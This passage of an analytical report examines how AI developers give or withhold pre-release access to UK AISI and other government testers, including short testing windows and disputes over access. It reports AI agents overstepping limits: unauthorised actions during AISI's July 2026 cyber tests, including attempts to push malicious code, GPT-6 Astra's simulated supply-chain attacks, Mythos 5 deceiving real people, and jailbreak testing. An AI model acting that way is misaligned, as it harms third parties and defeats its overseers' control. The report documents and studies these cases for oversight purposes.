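Anthropic may instead have limited Mythos 5.1 on its own initiative because it had just had a product switched off and expected trouble if it did otherwise. Or the restriction may have been a by-product of its vetting, if American applicants were quicker to approve, although this does not easily explain the case of UK AISI, which Anthropic already knew well. In both cases American policy would have influenced the decision without dictating it.

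Politico's earlier report of what the White House asked for does not show that UK AISI failed to get Claude Opus 5.5, or the two GPT-6 models that OpenAI released on the same day. ITPro therefore went further than the evidence when it counted a second refusal by Anthropic in September, after the launch of Opus 5.5.

### ENISA's wait, and what the restrictions were for

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer for access than UK AISI had for earlier Mythos models. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the export directive ended the offer within days. TNW reported that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in the second week of September. Mythos 5.1 was already out by then, but ENISA did not get access to it.

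The formal ban covered only 18 of the roughly 100 days between the June offer and the start of ENISA's tests. Some of the remaining time may have been spent on ordinary negotiation, since the EU and Anthropic had been talking for weeks before the first American order, and some on waiting for the US government to approve foreign partners. The timing also suggests that Europeans were getting a model after Americans had moved on to its successor, as would happen if Americans had a head start, but this is only one case.

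The security argument for a head start is reasonable. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and whoever gets it first can act first. Each additional organisation with the less restricted version is another place where someone could steal an account or copy a working attack. The American government is responsible for American hospitals and power stations, so it understandably cares who can use such a model before the flaws in their software are fixed.

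The argument is much weaker for UK AISI. The institute belongs to a close ally and had tested Anthropic's earlier models. American companies already had access, and a few more accounts for the institute's staff would add little to the risk. British networks run much of the same software as American ones, so Americans may also need to repair flaws that British testers find. Chatham House argued that shutting out foreign safety institutes would not make the United States readier for a crisis caused by AI and would weaken the evidence that allies rely on. If officials worried about a leak, they could have let UK AISI test on Anthropic's premises or alongside American testers, but there is no report that they offered either.

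A US-first rule also makes other governments depend on how quickly and how well the Americans test. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI had more capacity overall than its American counterpart. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) supports his comparison, putting the American institute's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. By November the institute had been renamed again, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and the White House had asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office. The institute can borrow specialists from other agencies, so its budget understates what the government can do, but it is still an odd choice for the tester that developers must go to first.

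Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, saw the exclusion as "just the start of what is to come". He thought American officials increasingly treat their country's lead in AI as a security asset. They can see a British-led network of testing institutes that depends on early access to American models, he argued, as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relied on UK AISI for more than another two years "unserious".

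McBride's account is similar to the British officials' complaint about protectionism, and both are compatible with the security argument. A government can sincerely want to protect its own networks first and also like the advantage this gives its companies. The official's phrase, "because they're American companies", could reflect either motive. But it doesn't easily explain why the request, as reported, named only OpenAI and Anthropic, since Google is also American.

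One explanation is that the administration was still punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Mishcon de Reya raised this possibility about the June directive two days after it was issued. However, the court's finding concerned the Pentagon's measures, and the September request also went to OpenAI, which was not in a comparable dispute. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain had brought the exclusion on itself by regulating online speech, but nothing the American official told Politico supports that.

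### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which carried Reuters' summary, said American developers could again give UK AISI early access without running afoul of the administration. Neither the companies nor the White House commented at first. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change. Narayan himself credited a recent summit with King Charles, which he said had helped ministers and technology executives to talk, according to NDTV Profit.

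In a speech on 12 October, Narayan said that UK AISI's scientists were now carrying out "rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Indian Express noted that he did not name the other models, and that ministers had never confirmed any general loss of access. Stan's second article, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, described the announcement as a promise that Britain would keep its early access.

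Gemini 4 Argon is a weak example of restored access because it is a Google model, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. By naming it, the minister could announce good news without saying whether either company had sent anything. When asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

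Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November that the Americans had restored access after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The request may have been in force for much longer, particularly if the American official was right to call it standing policy. It is also unknown how many models UK AISI missed in that time, and only Mythos 5.1 has been confirmed.

The British government responded by announcing another £120 million for UK AISI before the budget on 28 October, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money will pay for better tests but will not give UK AISI a right to access models. An Act of Parliament could create that right, but a company could then face contradictory orders from London and Washington.

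Better evidence that OpenAI was sharing models came in early December, when UK AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported the tests. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks earlier, but it said that the institute had tested a pre-release version, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The version UK AISI tested had its cyber safeguards switched off, so the institute had deep access to a very capable model, of the kind that the White House had wanted to delay.

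This fits the view that OpenAI would share models when its government allowed it to. It doesn't clearly confirm that view, because OpenAI may have been sharing models throughout. Nobody has identified an OpenAI model that the institute lacked access to while the request was in force.

Anthropic would be the more useful comparison, since UK AISI is known to have missed one of its models. If the government was the obstacle, the institute should have received the next Mythos model before its release. That model, Mythos 5.2, was out by 21 November. *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the model's public counterpart, describes a verification programme through which security teams can apply for Mythos 5.2, but does not mention UK AISI. Neither Anthropic nor the institute is known to have said whether a British test took place. A test would be good evidence that Anthropic had been waiting for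 permission in September. If Anthropic left the institute out again, even though the request had been withdrawn and OpenAI was sharing its models, the decision would need another explanation.

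## The view that release schedules came first

Critics of the developers think a company releases a model when competition requires it, gives government testers whatever time is left, and looks for a more respectable reason afterwards if the testers miss out. They consider this a simpler explanation than unready procedures, secrecy, nationality or pressure from Washington.

The critics' view that release schedules came first is easy to believe but hard to test, because every developer gains from launching early. OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing when they gave UK AISI pre-release access to o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so competition alone can't explain why a developer shares one model and not another. If the launch date was the obstacle, the developer should give access late rather than never, because testing can't delay a model that is already on sale. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fits this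 prediction well, but Meta's two years without an agreement and Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos 5.1 within the United States after its launch do not.

### How a launch date squeezes out a test

Developers often finish a model shortly before launching it, but a thorough test can take weeks. The timeline below illustrates this with invented dates. It assumes five days for quick automated tests and two weeks for the standard tests that UK AISI runs when the quick tests' results look worrying.

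| Illustrative date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 days before launch | The developer has a nearly final version of the model |
| 10 days before launch | Engineers finish the model and send it to the institute |
| 5 days before launch | Quick tests show a rise in a dangerous ability, and the testers ask for two more weeks |
| Launch day | The testers still need nine days |

The developer can delay the launch by nine days, which costs it sales and may let a rival launch first. It can keep the date and let the testers finish after the public has the model. Or it can send the testers the nearly final version 30 days before launch. The same 19 days of testing would then end 11 days before launch, but the tested model would differ slightly from the released one.

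A delay hurts the developer, while other people bear much of the risk from a model that nobody outside the company has tested. The developer therefore has a reason to keep its release date even if everyone at the company would welcome the test. If the schedule leaves too little time for testing, the testers can look slow to outsiders. Companies asked UK AISI to work faster in early 2024, perhaps because the institute was slow or perhaps because they had left it too little time.

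### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival models on common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Google called the release "experimental" and published no safety report with it. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish such reports for major releases more powerful than the best existing models.

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the report was missing because the model was experimental. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results at the model's full production launch. Until then, the company wanted to release the model in a limited way, collect users' feedback and improve it. But according to TIME, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users a few days before she spoke.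 Google explained on X that "we want to get our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap".

On 9 April, Google did not answer direct questions from Fortune about UK AISI's involvement in testing the model, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. A spokesperson did say that the model had undergone testing before its release. Google published a short safety report on 16 April, 22 days after the release, that did not mention outside testers. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with details of specific tests, which referred to "third-party external testers" without naming them. In that document, Google concluded that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous advances in areas including hacking.

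On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments Google had signed at the 2024 Seoul summit. PauseAI's British branch organised their open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), whose page lists 63 parliamentarians. The signatories came from more than ten parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The lawmakers asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and to state for every release which governments and outside organisations tested the model and exactly when.

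Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. A spokesperson told TIME that the company's models went through rigorous safety checks by UK AISI and others "as part of our development process", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". The company confirmed that it had shared the model with UK AISI and three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but said that UK AISI had received it only after the release on 25 March.

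Most readers would assume that a check made during development was made before release. Google's sentence is accurate only if a model that hundreds of millions of people can use is still in development. The lawmakers had complained mainly that Google would not say who had tested the model. The late access became known five months after the release, through Google's answers to TIME.

In Seoul, Google agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which does not require a government test. It also agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. Google's silence through the spring and summer is hard to reconcile with this second commitment. PauseAI makes a similar distinction, accusing Google of violating the spirit of the first commitment and explicitly violating the second.

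The June 2023 promise of "early or priority access" is harder to reconcile with what Google DeepMind did. Late access fulfils that promise only if the institute received something that free users did not, such as a version without safeguards, and Google has not said that it did.

The launch schedule is the most likely explanation for the delay, since Google wanted to get the model to people "asap". But this is an inference, because Doshi was explaining the missing report, and Google has given no public reason for the late access. Google may also have decided that its own tests were enough. The institute's procedures and worries about secrecy are weak explanations, because Google DeepMind had already dealt with both when it shared Gemini Ultra more than a year earlier. An American request to withhold the model is also a weak explanation, because no such request is known.

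Other companies besides Google were also late to publish their safety work. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that his group was concerned about other companies too and had focused on Google because it was nearby. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, the same delay as Google's. By the end of August, xAI had published none for Grok 4, which it had released in July. These cases show that companies often launched products before publishing safety reports, but not whether government testers had the models in time.

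### What counts as deployment

The Seoul commitments require companies to do certain work before they "deploy" a model. If an experimental release is not a deployment, a company can release a model to the public, finish the outside tests and the report later, and still claim to have met the commitments. The lawmakers' definition of deployment would prevent this.

Experimental releases can be sensible. Software companies often give unfinished products to volunteers, who find faults the company's own staff missed, and a developer that hosts its model can correct or withdraw it. If Google had limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to a few thousand invited users and watched closely for misuse, the release would have carried much less risk than a general launch, and Google could reasonably have waited for the outside tests before releasing the model more widely.

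Google did not limit the release in that way. Once all free users had the model, someone seeking help with a cyberattack could use it as easily as any finished product. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared this with a carmaker asking the public for feedback on what happens when the brakes fail. According to PauseAI, the version that Google renamed a "preview" in April was essentially the same model. The word "experimental" described Google's plans for the model but did not limit what people could do with it. Using the label to excuse missing safety work redefined deployment without justifying the delay.

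Some evaluators think even the lawmakers' definition comes too late. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, argued in July 2026 that public release was no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. Axios quoted him in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, shortly after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. If he is right, outside testers need access while the developer is still training the model.

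Earlier access would also ease the time pressure, since testers could do much of their work before the developer set a launch date. They would still need to check the finished product, because safeguards against criminal misuse are among the last things a developer finishes, and criminals mostly have to wait for the public release to use a model.

### Shrinking test windows

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. Eight people familiar with the matter said staff and testing groups had recently been given just days to assess its models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that they sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the change reckless. Some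 OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI shortened the tests to keep its lead over rival laboratories, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

All three accounts rest on the same newspaper report, so they do not confirm one another. OpenAI defended itself by pointing to automated tools and to tests on nearly final models, which partly answers the criticism. Automation lets a team do in days what once took weeks, and GPT-4's six months is a generous standard because testers were still inventing many of their methods then. But automation helps less with a study in which biologists work with a model and other experts grade the results. In under a week, UK AISI could run little beyond its quick tests. The reported figures describe OpenAI's testers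 in general, though, so the institute may have had longer.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic wrote on its launch page for Fable 5 that UK AISI had "made progress" towards a universal jailbreak "within a brief initial testing window". A universal jailbreak gets round a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks. Anthropic also reported that outsiders it had invited to look for faults had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and that its other outside testers had not found one either.

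Three days later, when it objected to the American export directive, Anthropic said it had worked with the American government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams to attack the safeguards for "thousands of hours in total" in the weeks before launch. This and the earlier description can both be true, because a team of ten people works about 400 hours a week and the total covers every organisation involved. Anthropic could also accurately say that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but this is less reassuring because the tester that had made progress had only a short time to try.

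UK AISI had another chance to examine the underlying model. According to the system card, the safety document that Anthropic published at launch, the institute measured the hacking abilities of "early checkpoints", versions saved during training. This is the earlier-version option in the illustrative timeline. It works reasonably well for testing abilities but less well for testing safeguards, because an early version may not have the same safeguards as the released model.

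Fable 5's safeguards were new, and Anthropic had developed them quickly. In April it had restricted the first Mythos model to a handful of organisations because it judged that no existing safeguards were good enough. It released a public model of the same class less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch to double the number of people working on the problem. Nobody can spend long testing safeguards that engineers are still building, which probably explains part of the short testing window. Still, Anthropic chose the launch date and could have left a fortnight between finishing the safeguards and releasing the model.

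The company said openly that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could. To avoid waiting for more precise safeguards, it set the existing ones to block some harmless requests. That is a fairly responsible way to hurry, because the drawback is that customers get a weaker model's answer to those requests. But it depends on the safeguards being hard to break, and UK AISI had only begun to test whether they were.

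The problem extended beyond Fable 5. Some testers told Axios in July that they were getting far less time before release, sometimes days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model, with a limit on requests, so they soon reached the limit and could not finish large tests before the launch. Two weeks of access with such a limit may be less useful than a few days without one, so the dates alone can make a test look more thorough than it was.

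### Why testers seldom complain

Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, told Axios that companies give access to their private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He thought short windows, limited connections and expensive tests all followed from this dependence. Geoffrey Irving had described UK AISI's position similarly the year before, although the institute, unlike a private evaluator, would keep its government funding if a developer cut it off.

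The people who complained to the Financial Times and Axios about short testing windows were mostly anonymous, and Chan could speak more freely because he had left METR. They may have been the most dissatisfied testers, in which case the typical window is longer than their accounts suggest. Many other testers with the same complaint may also have kept quiet. Anthropic's description of UK AISI's window as "brief" is better evidence than the anonymous complaints or Chan's account, because the company had no obvious reason to understate its length.

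Lawmakers have demanded that developers publish the dates on which each outside tester received a model and finished work. Readers could then see when a testing window was short without any tester having to complain. Developers would not have to reveal the test questions or the faults testers found. Publication would also protect a company that had given testers plenty of time, because critics could no longer assume that it had rushed. Dates would not show how many requests testers could send or which version they had, so developers would need to disclose those too.

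### The case for shorter tests

One good reply to the charge that developers rush is that a small improvement on an existing model needs less testing. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would publish no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. If a company has already tested a stronger model thoroughly, a weaker one is unlikely to add much danger, and government testers with limited staff would probably agree to skip it.

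That argument does not help Google, which advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as better than its rivals. Fable 5's new safeguards also needed a full test, even though the model could be called incremental. Its underlying model was only modestly better at hacking than the Mythos model, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations in April. But Fable 5 went to everyone, and the safeguards were the only barrier between the public and those abilities.

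Developers also say that their internal tests are enough, or nearly enough. Google had run its own before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic carried out most of the evaluations of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in-house. A company's staff can test a model throughout its training and know it better than outside testers do. If their work is thorough, a short government test at the end is an additional check. But the same company sets the tests, judges the results and profits from the launch. UK AISI made progress against Fable 5's safeguards after other outside testers had failed to find a universal jailbreak, which suggests that an independent team can add something in a short time. This is a single case, however, and the institute had not broken the safeguards.

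Delaying a launch also delays the model's benefits. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it said that its models were helping defenders secure critical software, and that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of its experts' drug-design work about tenfold. If those claims are right, customers and patients lose something each time a launch slips. But Anthropic was describing its own product, and a two-week test postpones such benefits by only two weeks. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often such tests find a serious fault in time to fix it.

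Testers also cannot have as long as they want, because the search for jailbreaks never ends. Anthropic argued in June that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, all new launches would essentially stop. A fixed testing period would address this concern if developers and testers agreed beforehand which findings would extend it.

Competition is harder for one company to solve alone, because a developer that waits for testing may lose customers to one that does not. This is a good argument for giving every developer the same minimum testing period, but a weaker excuse for cutting a particular test, since the company knows months ahead that a new model is coming and can plan for two weeks of testing as it does for computing capacity.

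After the June dispute, Anthropic showed that it could make room for government testers. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on the day the export controls ended, it promised designated government partners "expanded early access" to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The partners would receive the models and their safeguards before broad release and work alongside Anthropic's technical staff. The company set no minimum length for these tests. It made the promise while describing its work with the American government, which had just forced it to withdraw two products. UK AISI does not have that power over developers.

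## What happened when government testers did get access

Developers have withheld models partly because they feared that access would lead to a leak, a missed launch date or a lawsuit. Outsiders can check whether any of these happened when developers did give access, and what the developers gained from it.

### The joint tests of late 2024

In autumn 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart, then called US AISI, tested two models together before release: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests, and both gave their findings to each developer before launch.

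The institutes did not publish the length of either test. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* refer only to a "limited period" of access. The American institute signed its agreements with the two companies on 29 August, so it probably had the upgraded Sonnet for less than eight weeks. An outside evaluator quoted in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) said independent testers used to get about five weeks with a model before launch, but by July 2026 sometimes got only five days.

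Testers spent part of their time making the tests work. They first ran a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for problems that made the model seem weaker than it was. They fixed these, ran the full set and wrote a report. With o1, the full run still had some faults, so they made more corrections and ran everything again. OpenAI had sent an early version that had trouble using software tools and lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version. UK AISI had described this problem in general terms that October, and with o1 it took up part of a short testing period.

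In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned against taking the results as evidence that the model was safe or fit for release. They called the findings preliminary and limited to a few subjects, and said an updated version might behave differently. They expected ordinary users, who would have much longer with the model, to find more ways to improve its performance and get past its safeguards. The institutes planned longer tests after release, as far as their agreements with the companies allowed.

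The published accounts also contain small errors. For one group of hacking tasks, NIST put o1's success rate at 36% and the best comparison model's at 46%, but the full report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives 46% for both. The Sonnet report gives two release dates for the same model. A developer could reasonably ask to check such details before publication, but errors this small would not justify refusing a test.

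The Sonnet test partly shows what happens when testers find a fault, which the companies had asked about in February 2024. Both institutes got past the safeguards on the version they tested. In most cases, the American institute did so with methods that were already public. Anthropic released the model, and the institutes published the finding four weeks later. Anthropic may have fixed some of the weaknesses before the launch, but neither institute reported that it did. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, then said the results raised "alarming questions about the state of AI safety". This hurt Anthropic's reputation, but only modestly, since the institutes had also pointed out that other companies' safeguards were vulnerable.

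Nobody has reported that either test delayed a launch, leaked a secret or led to a legal claim. The developers also received help they could not easily buy. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the US government's cybersecurity agency helped with the hacking tests of o1, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

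The two tests count against the argument that access had to wait for settled procedures. The American institute completed one of them less than eight weeks after signing its agreement with Anthropic. It ran its hacking tests of o1 on Inspect, software that UK AISI had released for free that May, so it did not have to build everything itself. But by then UK AISI had spent most of a year with the chance to improve the procedures that companies complained about in February, so the earlier test of Gemini Ultra is better evidence of what was possible when they complained.

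### Sharing safeguards in 2025

Developers did not have to reveal many secrets for the 2024 tests, but they did for the work that followed. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of that later work on 12 September 2025, OpenAI in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

| Work | What the testers received | Weaknesses found | Time to fix them |
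|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with CAISI | Early access to ChatGPT Agent, then the released product | Two | One business day |
| OpenAI with UK AISI | Models without certain safeguards, unreleased safeguard prototypes, internal policy on biological misuse, the written reasoning of its safety monitors | More than a dozen detailed reports | Not stated |
| Anthropic with both institutes | Models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, safeguard designs, a record of known weaknesses, live scores from its filters | No total given | Not stated |

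OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so UK AISI's testers could keep trying after an ordinary attacker would have lost access. Anthropic gave the testers its list of known weaknesses, which would be very useful to a criminal. UK AISI confirmed in its note *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both companies had shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

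The companies' accounts are less precise about repairs than some later coverage. OpenAI said only that it had "triaged" the reports of a dozen or more flaws, meaning it sorted them by importance. Some reports led to changes in the product, others to changes in how the company enforced its rules or to further training of its filters. The reports covered ChatGPT Agent as well as GPT-5. OpenAI did not say it had dealt with every report before a launch, though CEPA wrote that it fixed all the flaws before releasing GPT-5. OpenAI also reported that, in UK AISI's view, the safeguards became substantially stronger during the work.

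Anthropic said one finding led it to restructure its safeguards, because fixing that fault alone would have left others like it. It was still using another finding to improve its defences when it published its account. Both responses are better than a quick repair, but they take longer, and Anthropic did not give dates.

Nobody has reported that either institute leaked any of this material. But the evidence comes from companies and government bodies that were announcing a success and would probably not have mentioned a small leak. Stronger evidence is that by July 2026 UK AISI was testing the internal monitors of leading AI companies, according to its list of publications. Developers would probably not have allowed this if the earlier work had gone badly.

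The companies had also withheld their most valuable secrets. Neither reported handing over model weights, and in May 2026 The Star reported that UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. The 2025 work shows that a developer can share dangerous information about its safeguards while protecting its weights and training methods.

The work took a lot of staff time. OpenAI built special versions of its systems for UK AISI, and the two teams met about once a week from May until the release of GPT-5 in August. Anthropic and the testers were in daily contact at critical moments. In 2024, Jack Clark complained that testing was very difficult to implement. That seems fair for access this deep, but much less fair for testing through an ordinary account.

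OpenAI and UK AISI kept testing from delaying launches by not tying it to a single release. The work continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. CAISI also had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but found its two flaws by testing the released product. A developer that stops testing at launch may miss such flaws. The drawback of continuous testing is that the public has the product while testers are still looking for flaws.

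### British tests of American models

Anthropic gave UK AISI access to Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, even though it thought the model too dangerous for general release. The Star reported that no other government body outside the United States received the model for safety testing. Anthropic's decision is hard to reconcile with the home-government argument that a British test of an American model will add work and risk without adding much knowledge.

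The institute tested whether the model could break into computer networks without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. The model could not finish a second simulation based on industrial systems. The simulated networks had no staff defending them, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

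Anthropic was willing to repeat the test about a month later and sent a newer version. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three.

Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic launched its programme for selected partners. They used access that Anthropic had given a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The case is a reason to limit how many organisations have access to such a model, but not to single out a government tester. The test could hardly have delayed a launch, because Anthropic was not planning to sell the model to the public.

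Anthropic gained credibility from the test. A company that calls its own product too dangerous to sell may seem to be advertising it, but a government institute's results are harder to dismiss. Willison (2026) wrote in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that the British analysis supported Anthropic's claims about the model's ability to find security flaws. The British government also benefited. Its AI minister said "We've taken action based on our findings", according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*, though he did not describe the action. A secret American test of the same model would have given British banks and hospitals less information.

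On 28 September 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, AISI reported that in simulations the model made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (software that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. In its safety overview, OpenAI had described Astra as significantly less likely than its predecessor to take harmful actions such as destroying data or getting round controls. Both statements could be true, because OpenAI was describing web browsing and office work, while AISI had simulated a cyberattack.

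Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reported that OpenAI left independent findings of that kind of behaviour out of the launch announcement but included them in the system card. (Socket sells software security tools, so it benefits from publicity about this danger.) OpenAI therefore knew of results like these when it launched the model and released it anyway.

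OpenAI had slowed Astra's development earlier because it wanted stronger protections around the model, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). There is no report that it was waiting for UK AISI. No leak or legal claim is known to have followed the British test. Even after the embarrassing publication, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra before release. This is somewhat encouraging for testers who worry that they will lose access if they criticize a developer, although OpenAI may have had other reasons to stay on good terms with the British government.

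### The cyber test that reached real people

The best evidence that access can go wrong comes from UK AISI's own cyber tests in July 2026, in which AI agents with open internet access took 19 unauthorised actions. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) traced the actions to 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

The behaviour began on 25 July. The institute's security staff noticed it on 28 July, when they saw unusual data leaving a test system, and stopped the tests within about an hour. Until then, no system had been monitoring the runs for such actions in real time. The institute had also set up some tasks wrongly, so that they appeared to require going beyond the permitted limits. It admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable.

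The institute conceded that in several cases only a person's caution had prevented harm. A volunteer who maintains public software refused malicious code from one agent. If the volunteer had accepted it, the victims might have asked a court to decide whether the institute, Anthropic or both should pay. GitHub, the website where much of this took place, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service, but no lawsuit has been reported.

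A developer could fairly use this incident to ask for conditions on future cyber tests, such as a restricted internet connection and someone watching the agents. The institute itself promised both changes, and on 1 October it published an update on its completed and remaining security work. The incident is a much weaker reason to refuse tests that need no internet connection, including most questions about biology. OpenAI and Anthropic had also reported agents going beyond their limits in tests outside the institute, so withholding a model from the British government would not have removed the risk.

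The incident happened five weeks before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test. OpenAI's model was also involved, to a much smaller extent, but OpenAI still shared Astra. Even if the incident influenced Anthropic, it probably did not create a legal or technical obstacle for every developer.

### Why developers take part

Testing by UK AISI is voluntary, and officials have given different explanations for why companies agree to it. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported officials as saying that companies had come forward because the institute was "world leading". *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* (Hersey, 2025) reported a less flattering explanation from Oliver Ilott, the institute's director at the time, who told a standards summit that companies want to know about any dangers in their software.

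The two explanations fit together, since a company looking for faults will prefer testers who are good at finding them. The 2025 work supports Ilott's account, because both companies shared far more than a publicity exercise would have required and changed their safeguards afterwards. Developers also get help from people they would otherwise have to compete to hire. The Star reported that many of the institute's staff had turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, and that staff other than senior leaders earn at most £145,000. British taxpayers pay for this work, and the developers get the results. CEPA adds that hiring experts from Google DeepMind and other laboratories helped the institute win the companies' trust, although it also raised the worry that these experts could carry secrets between competitors.

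Developers must also have motives other than finding dangers, because a company that mainly wanted to find them would have every new model tested, especially the strongest, rather than share one and withhold the next. Some of these other motives are political. OpenAI wrote that the work builds trust in its systems and lets it show governments the state of the technology. Leading American companies have also argued for voluntary oversight instead of strict legal requirements, as Jackson noted when the first American agreements were signed, and a record of successful voluntary tests helps them make that case.

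Good relations with Britain may also have commercial value. In April 2026, while UK AISI was testing Mythos Preview, officials hoped to persuade Anthropic to expand in Britain, City AM reported. Google DeepMind agreed to a wider research partnership with UK AISI in December 2025, less than four months after lawmakers had criticised the company over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind may have wanted to repair its reputation, or the two sides may have been discussing the partnership long before the criticism.

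These motives can disappear quickly. A company that shares models to please one government may stop when another becomes more important to it, and a company that shares them to avoid regulation has less reason to once regulation becomes less likely. The desire to find faults should last longer, but it conflicts with the launch schedule at every release.

### How far the comparison goes

All of these cases come from developers that had decided to give access. A company with ten models might share only the nine it expects to cause no trouble. If its judgement is good, the record will contain nine harmless tests, and nobody will learn what would have happened with the tenth. The companies that refused most often are missing, so the cases provide little evidence about whether Meta would have faced some special difficulty.

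Developers and governments are also more likely to publicise a test that went well. UK AISI keeps much of its research private and did not publish its biology findings from either joint test in 2024. A company that suffered a small leak, or postponed a launch by a week to fix a fault, would have little reason to announce it. The lack of reported harm is therefore weak evidence against small problems like these, but it is good evidence against a disaster such as stolen weights appearing online, which outsiders would probably have noticed.

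A successful test of one model also does not prove that access to another was possible. In June 2026 an American order would have made a British test of Fable 5 illegal, even though the test of Mythos Preview had succeeded two months earlier. Newer models can also be riskier to test. The upgraded Sonnet solved about a third of the public hacking challenges that the American institute set it in 2024, and an unprotected version could do little damage if a tester made a mistake. But in 2026 Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to deceive real people, so a developer had good reason to ask how a tester would contain an unprotected version.
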